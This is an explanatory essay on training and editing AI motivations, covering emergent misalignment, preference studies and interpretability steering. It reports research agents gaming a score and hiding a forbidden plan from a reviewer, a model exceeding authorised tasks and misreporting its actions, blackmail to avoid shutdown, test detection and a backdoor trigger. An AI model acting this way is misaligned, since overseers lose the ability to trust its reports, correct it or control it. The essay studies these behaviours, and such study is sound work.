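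The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different original models, so the numbers don't contain a code for "owl" that any model could learn. The instruction to love owls slightly changes which digits the teacher produces. A student with the same weights can reproduce that change by moving toward the teacher, which also gives it a liking for owls. Cloud and colleagues proved that a single, sufficiently small step of training on a teacher's output can't move such a student away from the teacher, though real training takes many steps.

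Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a way of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction built from a small number of patterns. The number of patterns is the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 8, or about 66,000.

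Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with several animals on Qwen, a small open model, asking each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students of a teacher with a preference for wolves did so in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues think that at intermediate ranks the student has too little capacity to copy the digits alone, so it copies them together with the teacher's preference. The best rank differed between animals, and a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank.

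The student's preference also depended on the opening instructions, which during training identified the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers removed these instructions from the test, the share of wolves in the rank-32 students' answers fell from 50% to 13%. Someone who tested the model without them could easily have missed the preference.

These results don't settle what happened with the owls, because Cloud and colleagues trained their main models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works. Having a favourite animal is also much less than having an interest. Students sometimes gave unprompted signs of enthusiasm, such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", but the experiments didn't test whether they would choose to find out about cats when free to do something else. Still, the researchers who ran the first study could have read all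 their data without learning what they were teaching.

### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a related experiment with visibly faulty training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code containing a security hole that the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, and some said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

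A comparison model was trained on equally insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and it did not become hostile. Since the code was the same, the difference must come from what the request implied about the assistant. One plausible explanation is that pretraining had already given the network a pattern for malicious characters, and becoming slightly more like such a character was an easy way to fit all 6,000 examples at once.

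Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident, and they remark that a mature science of alignment would be able to predict such effects. This is good evidence for the weak reading, because the team knew the examples, the algorithm and the behaviour they were training, and the change in the model's character still surprised them.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven across questions. They tried to prevent it by changing the learning schedule, but failed. However, they could use the network's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would prompt misbehaviour. So measurements from inside a network may improve prediction even though nobody can yet explain the mechanism.

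### Preferences nobody specified

Developers specify some of a model's preferences, but it may acquire others from its training text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for these by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from a list of 500 outcomes. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order to cancel any habit of picking the first.

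They then assigned each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1.2, y has 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the input is 1 and the model should choose x 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better than small ones. Larger models also seldom had circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the triples tested produced circular preferences.

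The most controversial result concerned the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N people from each country. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as N American lives when ln(N) = 2.3, so N is about 10. They reported roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o, although asking the model directly may produce a denial of such a preference.

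*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with a five-point scale whose middle option was "no preference". GPT-4o chose the middle option for every pair. On a four-point scale without a middle option, a ranking of countries reappeared. The paper also shows that trivial changes, such as reversing the order of survey answers, often moved models' answers by more than a typical difference between countries.

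The criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. Someone with no real preference who breaks ties by habit would look decisive in a forced choice. But a habit doesn't easily explain why the answers varied so regularly with the number of lives, and "no preference" may also be an answer that training taught the model to give. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models ranked investments in a fairly stable order while the strength of their preferences varied. If that holds for lives as well, the order of countries may be meaningful even though the ten-to-one exchange rate probably isn't.

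Models' choices are more convincing evidence when the models have to act on them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Models chose the shorter version more often for dull jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of job required the same amount of writing. The difference was larger in more capable models.

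In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Most preferred questions that invited the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything, which was usually a contemplative essay (336 of 400 texts).

In the experiment closest to the bird machine in the park, each model had free time with a computer and a web connection. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. GPT-5.4's reading looks a little like an interest in astronomy, but each session lasted at most ten turns and the model carried nothing over to the next.

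Wang and colleagues argue that companies wouldn't deliberately train an aversion to tedious work, since customers pay for such work. That seems right, but it doesn't show where the aversion came from. The team couldn't test the models as they were before fine-tuning, so the aversion may come from the pretraining text, in which people often complain about tedious work. Other models labelled the questions, and a label such as "unwelcome truth" may correlate with some other feature that the tested models were avoiding.

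Both studies look for preferences that belong to a model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model resembles one person with a fixed character. It treats a model's values as a spread of possible responses that depends on what the model learned, the context, and its reasoning before it answers. The wolf experiment fits this description well. For an engineer, this means the question "does this model care about birds?" may have no answer until someone specifies the conversation.

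### Ten faults and a team of automated researchers

The best recent evidence that training can correct a motivation comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten faults, including flattery, deception, power seeking and invented facts, in small open models that showed them. For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor.

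Three to five tests measured each fault. The score on each test was the fraction of the untrained model's shortfall from a perfect result that the new training removed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method had to improve the result on every test for its geometric mean to be above 0. For example, scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.3, but their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0, which is 0. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

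For all ten faults, the best method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the faults in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. Methods developed on a single test didn't carry over in this way, so the variety of the tests seems to matter a lot.

The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight researchers with experience of AI safety had up to eight hours each to design a method, but couldn't test and revise it. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Each winning method was also the best of about 150, so its score somewhat overstates how good it is.

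This is strong evidence that people can change a motivation without knowing how the network produces it. For power seeking, 95% of the methods trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. But many methods against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) also edited a pattern that earlier researchers had found inside networks.

The mitigation was only partial, however. In two flattery runs that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

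In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set, of about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some training in good behaviour, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same score that was used to measure its success.

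The agents had some unwanted motivations of their own. They were trying to raise a score, and although nobody had asked them to cheat, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it.

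### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

A month later, training produced a less welcome result in a much more powerful system. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, and in some of them gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first.

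The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, which was an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes how the company struggled to balance the two. Persistence is useful when an agent runs into a bug, but dangerous when the agent lacks permission to continue. Training that rewards finished work could easily encourage persistence in both cases. This is only a guess about Astra, since OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it announced the decision.

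According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to keep the same underlying model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The study by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to help, because their agents reduced deception and power seeking, among other faults. But the models were small and the tests were short. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and that their agents couldn't try hundreds of methods on such faults because each experiment would be slow.

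Astra is evidence that developers cannot reliably give a model the motivations they intend, even with the resources of a leading company. However, OpenAI's testing found the problem before the public had the model. The company detected the unwanted motivation from behaviour alone, without first understanding the mechanism.

### How much a test of behaviour can verify

Detecting a fault is easier than verifying that there isn't one. Suppose testers give the bird machine n independent trials and it never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour were p, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 3,000 failures in ten million uses.

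Even this calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model may also behave differently if something in a trial marks it as a test, and Wang and colleagues note that recent models often detect when they are being evaluated. When Chen and colleagues worked on larger models, they rejected any training method that made the models detect tests more often.

People can also make mistakes in the checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to make safe. The danger is greatest for questions without a clear test, such as what a model would do with far more power than it has now.

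Behavioural tests can fail badly, as an experiment by Betley and colleagues shows. In one version, they trained a model on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code when the request contained a trigger phrase and secure code otherwise. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions that included the phrase, but almost never to questions without it. A tester who didn't know the phrase could have questioned the model at length and concluded that it was harmless.

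## Finding and editing motivations inside a trained network

Somebody who could inspect a motivation inside the network wouldn't need to guess the trigger phrase. Carlsmith (2024) called this ability "read access" to an AI's motivations. "Write access" would let developers directly set the criteria the AI uses to judge its options. An engineer with read access to the bird machine could find out whether it is drawn to herons or to the water around them, and with write access could replace one attraction with the other.

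Carlsmith thinks that good enough write access to an AI's motivations would solve the problem of controlling them, apart from deciding which ones to write. He assumes that writing motivations requires reading them, since people have to see what they are changing. But reading them isn't enough, because developers might discover that an AI was plotting against them and still not know how to make it stop. He thought developers could neither read nor write the motivations of the models of the time. One researcher suggested to him that an AI's world model might be easier to read than its motivations. To predict what happens to a potato, an AI needs a concept of potatoes fairly close to ours, but it could be motivated by almost anything. Researchers have made more progress with concepts than with motivations.

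### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, its activity is a long list of numbers without labels. A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of changes to those numbers. The simplest way to find one is to run the network on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract the averages:

v = average activity with the concept − average activity without it

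To use the direction, an engineer adds a multiple of it to the activity h while the network is running:

h_new = h + α × v

Activation steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its internal activity as it runs. A number α scales the vector, and a negative α pushes the activity in the opposite direction.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. Two prompts about birds produce (3, 5) and (5, 3), which average (4, 4). Two prompts about trains produce (2, 1) and (0, −1), which average (1, 0). Subtracting the trains average from the birds average gives (3, 4), the direction for birds. A user then asks how to spend Saturday, and the layer produces (2, −1). Later layers score the answer "reedbed" by adding the two numbers, and "cinema" by subtracting the second from the first. The difference between the scores determines the probability of each answer, as in the reward model's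 formula.

| | Activity | Score for "reedbed" | Score for "cinema" | Chance of "reedbed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (2, −1) | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| Steering with α = 0.5 | (3.5, 1) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 88% |

The engineer doesn't have to know how the network computed either number. However, if another part of the network uses the first number to judge how urgent a message is, the steering changes that judgement too. The choice of prompts also matters because birds, unlike trains, are alive, so this direction might represent animals in general.

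A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anybody choosing the concepts first. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the directions, and each f measures how strongly its direction is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so nearly all the f's are 0 for any piece of text. Researchers then name a direction by looking at which texts make its f large. They can steer the network by holding that f at a high value.

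### The Golden Gate Bridge

In May 2024 Anthropic used this method on its chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the millions of directions responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. The researchers held this direction at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then said it was the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public try a version, which suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars.

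Anthropic's researchers could pick the Golden Gate Bridge from a list of features, whereas nobody could have told Mr B.'s doctors which stimulator setting would make him love Johnny Cash. In this respect their demonstration came closer to programming an interest than any of the experiments on living brains.

It was still a poor imitation of an interest, mainly because the model brought up the bridge constantly, even where it was irrelevant. That doesn't necessarily mean the model liked the bridge, just as a person can have a tune stuck in their head without liking it.

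### A maze and a piece of cheese

A network that moves through a maze gives better evidence about pursuit, because anyone can see where it goes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point of choice, predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy.

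About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in all. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the grids and found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese. When they set a single number in one of these grids to 5.5, the network often headed for the matching place in the maze instead of the real cheese.

The control was only partial, and places far from the usual route to the corner were hard to target. When the researchers edited one grid, the network gave each step towards the chosen square an average probability of about 0.65. Editing all 11 raised this only to about 0.70. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

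They also tried the contrast method. They recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity while it ran. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the network's tendency to turn towards the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Nothing in the formula suggests this asymmetry, and it surprised the researchers.

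These edits seem to have changed the network's information about where the cheese was, rather than what the network wanted. The 11 grids mainly record the cheese's location, and Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Similarly, moving a bird feeder changes where a birdwatcher looks without changing her interests. An engineer might still make use of such a grid. If a network goes wherever the grid has a high value, a program could make it approach herons by writing their positions into the grid, even if the network had never learned what a heron was.

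### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the contrast method for character traits. A developer describes a trait in ordinary language, and a language model writes instructions to show it, instructions to avoid it, and questions to ask. The program records the tested model's activity as it answers the questions under each set of instructions, then averages the activity for each set. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the difference between the two averages is the persona vector, and developers can use it to monitor or control the trait without retraining the model.

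Chen's team tested vectors for evil, flattery and invented facts on two small open models. Adding a vector brought out its trait and subtracting it suppressed the trait, but strong subtraction also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. The team also fine-tuned models on faulty data, such as wrong answers to math problems. This moved the models' activity along the vectors, and the size of the shift closely matched the increase in the unwanted trait. Developers could therefore use the vectors to check data before training on it.

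A less obvious remedy was to add the vector for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. While the vector supplies the trait, training needs to alter the weights less to produce it. This reduced the unwanted change with less damage to the model's general knowledge.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes work on the "Big Five" model of personality, which scores people on five dimensions, such as extraversion. Researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension, and combined them arithmetically to control several traits at once.

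A developer could give the same program the description "fascinated by birds". The program would build a vector from the model's answers to questions, so the vector would capture how a fascinated character talks, but it might not make an agent spend its free time on birds.

### Desperation and calm

More recent work has linked internal patterns to what a model does to reach a goal. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve and to blackmail somebody to avoid being shut down. The emotion patterns also seem to influence which options the model says it prefers.

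This pattern is closer to motivation than the bridge example is, because it changes how far the model will go to get an outcome. It doesn't determine which outcome the model pursues, much as dopamine drugs don't determine whether someone gambles or shops. Anthropic suggests that strengthening the pattern for calm could make a model less likely to write code that cheats. The company says none of this reveals whether the model feels anything.

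### Words a model hasn't said

Steering can show that a pattern has an effect, but a developer first has to know which pattern to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way of turning a model's activity into a list of words. They calculated how a tiny change in a middle layer would affect the last layer, both at the current word and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gave a table of numbers, J. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for every word in the model's vocabulary is then

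scores = W × J × h

where h is the activity in the middle layer and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into words. A high score means that the activity makes the model more likely to say the word at some point, even if it doesn't say it now. The averaging matters because a calculation from a single text would mix this general tendency with the particular use of the concept in that text.

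The team tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to please reward models with known biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this aim from users. Just before the model answered "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" were among its 25 highest-scoring words in some layers. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. But the researchers already knew the aim and were looking for those two words. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to notice them among ordinary words like "chat" and "assistant".

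In another test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which outcome it preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then made its answer begin with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" scored highly just afterwards. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the option it had been made to choose, so its answer gave no sign of the conflict.

The method can also help with models that detect when people are testing them. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" scored highly in its internal activity as it read. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model described the scenario as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused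 in the great majority of runs, often on ethical grounds. The method revealed that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test.

Editing these patterns can change a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French, and chose Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

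The Spanish result suggests that editing an interest may change only some of the behaviour related to it. A pattern may control what a model says about a subject and how it reasons about it, while a well-practised skill doesn't depend on that pattern. Such an edit might make the bird machine say that it was going out to look for moths, but not change its habit of following herons.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to design a training method. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained it only on its answers. It then behaved more honestly even in uninterrupted tasks. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now scored highly during the tasks, and removing the patterns for those words undid most of the improvement. This is indirect write access, because the researchers chose what to put into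 the model's reasoning but relied on training to put it there.

### Byrnes's plan to assign value to a concept

Activation steering makes a concept more active. In 2023, Byrnes proposed changing the value the AI assigns to a concept rather than the concept's activity. His plan is for a future AI that learns like a brain, with a world model that produces thoughts and a value function that scores them. A trained chatbot has no separate value function to edit in this way.

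He starts with a person who hears the coolest person they know declare that the moon is awesome, and becomes devoted to the moon. On his account, this raises the value that the person's brain gives to one concept. The value of a complex thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts, so moon posters and trips to the moon become attractive as well. Byrnes thinks an engineer could do the same to an AI with the concept of human flourishing:

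1. Train the AI until it understands human language, by which time it must have some concept of human flourishing.
2. Find the activity that stands for the concept, for example by recording what is active when people in videos say the words.
3. Study when that activity occurs and what it connects to, in case it stands for something else, such as people talking about flourishing.
4. Give the activity a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

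In the bird machine, the engineer might set "heron" to 10 and everything else to 0. If every part of a thought has equal weight, the machine would score its plans like this:

| Thought | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | 0 | 0 |
| Charge the battery in order to watch a heron | (0 + 10) / 2 | 5 |
| Look at a photograph of a heron | (0 + 10) / 2 | 5 |

The machine would have a reason to charge its battery only while it was thinking of the herons it could see afterwards. Byrnes doubts that a real agent could work out every such connection from scratch each time, so useful habits would have to acquire some value of their own. He accepts that the AI might then reflect on its life and decide to pursue the habits at the expense of flourishing.

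The photograph scores as well as the live bird because the same concept is active in both thoughts. Byrnes has a similar worry about flourishing, which he regards as a loose bundle of associations. No possible future would match it perfectly, so a powerful AI would look for the closest match. It might prevent people and societies from ever changing, because changed people would match less well, or even replace people with an endless game of The Sims. The associations could also break down as the AI learned more, and Byrnes doesn't know what it would then decide to care about.

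One safeguard would be to detect when the AI's concepts are breaking down and make it reject the plan it is considering. Byrnes is fairly hopeful that this can be detected. But an AI that constantly met such cases would do nothing, and he expects its developers to reduce its caution until it is useful, perhaps so far that the safeguard no longer protects anyone.

He is less worried that the AI would cheat by redefining flourishing as something easy to produce, because it would judge that plan by its present values. This reasoning also applies to mistaken values, as does Hinton's argument that a maternal instinct would last. One reader gave the example of someone who mistook a paper circle on the ceiling for the moon and would therefore guard the paper.

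Byrnes chose flourishing over helpfulness partly because people can point to examples of flourishing in videos. To find the activity for "I am being helpful", they would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell that from pretence by its actions. Gurnee's method might help, since it picked up words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, even when the task was innocent. But it picked up no such words on requests unrelated to programming.

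The plan is the least bad one Byrnes knows for an emergency in which someone has just published a dangerous brain-like algorithm. In the 2026 revision of his series, he was mildly sceptical that it would work but said he went back and forth. Nobody has tested it, because no such AI exists.

### How long an edit lasts

Activation steering works only while someone applies it, like the current in Mr B.'s electrodes. An engineer can make it permanent by storing the steering vector as a constant that the network always adds at the same layer. Mini and colleagues point out that their cheese vector amounts to such a constant. But if the constant lowers the network's reward in later training, the other weights can change to cancel it. Byrnes's AI would also keep learning, so he would have to protect the new value from ordinary updates.

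Readings of a model's internals can become unreliable for a similar reason. Developers who find a sign of deception might be tempted to train the model until the sign disappears. Carlsmith warns that a reading used this way has to stay accurate during training, which could remove the sign and leave the deception.

A reading can also be ambiguous from the start. Sofroniew's team found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant, as Gurnee and colleagues note. So a strong desperation signal while a model reads a sad story is no evidence that the model itself is about to do something desperate.

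### What the editors had to understand

Every successful edit depended on knowing something about the inside of the network, but usually much less than how it works.

| Edit | What the researchers had to find | What they could leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | A direction that responds to the bridge | How later layers turn it into sentences |
| Position of the cheese | Grids that track the cheese | How the network plans a route, and its other ways of tracking cheese |
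| Persona vectors | Examples of answers with and without the trait | What the trait consists of inside the network |
| Replacing "spider" with "ant" | The directions for both words | How the network looks up the number of legs |
| Byrnes's proposed edit | The concept, and the place where the AI stores its value | How the AI learned the concept |

Like the hunger neurons in mice, this counts against the middle reading of the claim if that reading requires an explanation of the whole mechanism. The reading is more plausible if it requires only enough knowledge to find the right part. The persona vectors nearly refute even that version, because a program finds the part automatically from a description in English.

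Most of these edits required nothing specific to neuroscience. Averaging, subtraction and the calculus behind J are ordinary mathematics, and the maze researchers found their grids by eye. The clearest influence of neuroscience is on Gurnee's work. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits much of the inspiration to a model of the brain by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux. In that model, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many parts of the brain can use. The theory suggested what to test in a language model, but it concerns access to information and does little to explain why a brain pursues one thing rather than another.

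Byrnes's plan takes more from neuroscience, because its division between thoughts and their values comes from his theory of the brain. But an engineer who had built a machine with a separate value function would know where to make the edit without that theory.

Studying networks may also help researchers understand brains. Anthropic hopes its findings will give neuroscientists new hypotheses, since a network is much easier to study than a brain. The Luo Lab at Stanford considers it debatable whether the way a language model handles emotion can teach us about emotion in brains. It thinks there is more to learn from trying to understand the model, because researchers can inspect every component and still not know the principles by which the components work together.
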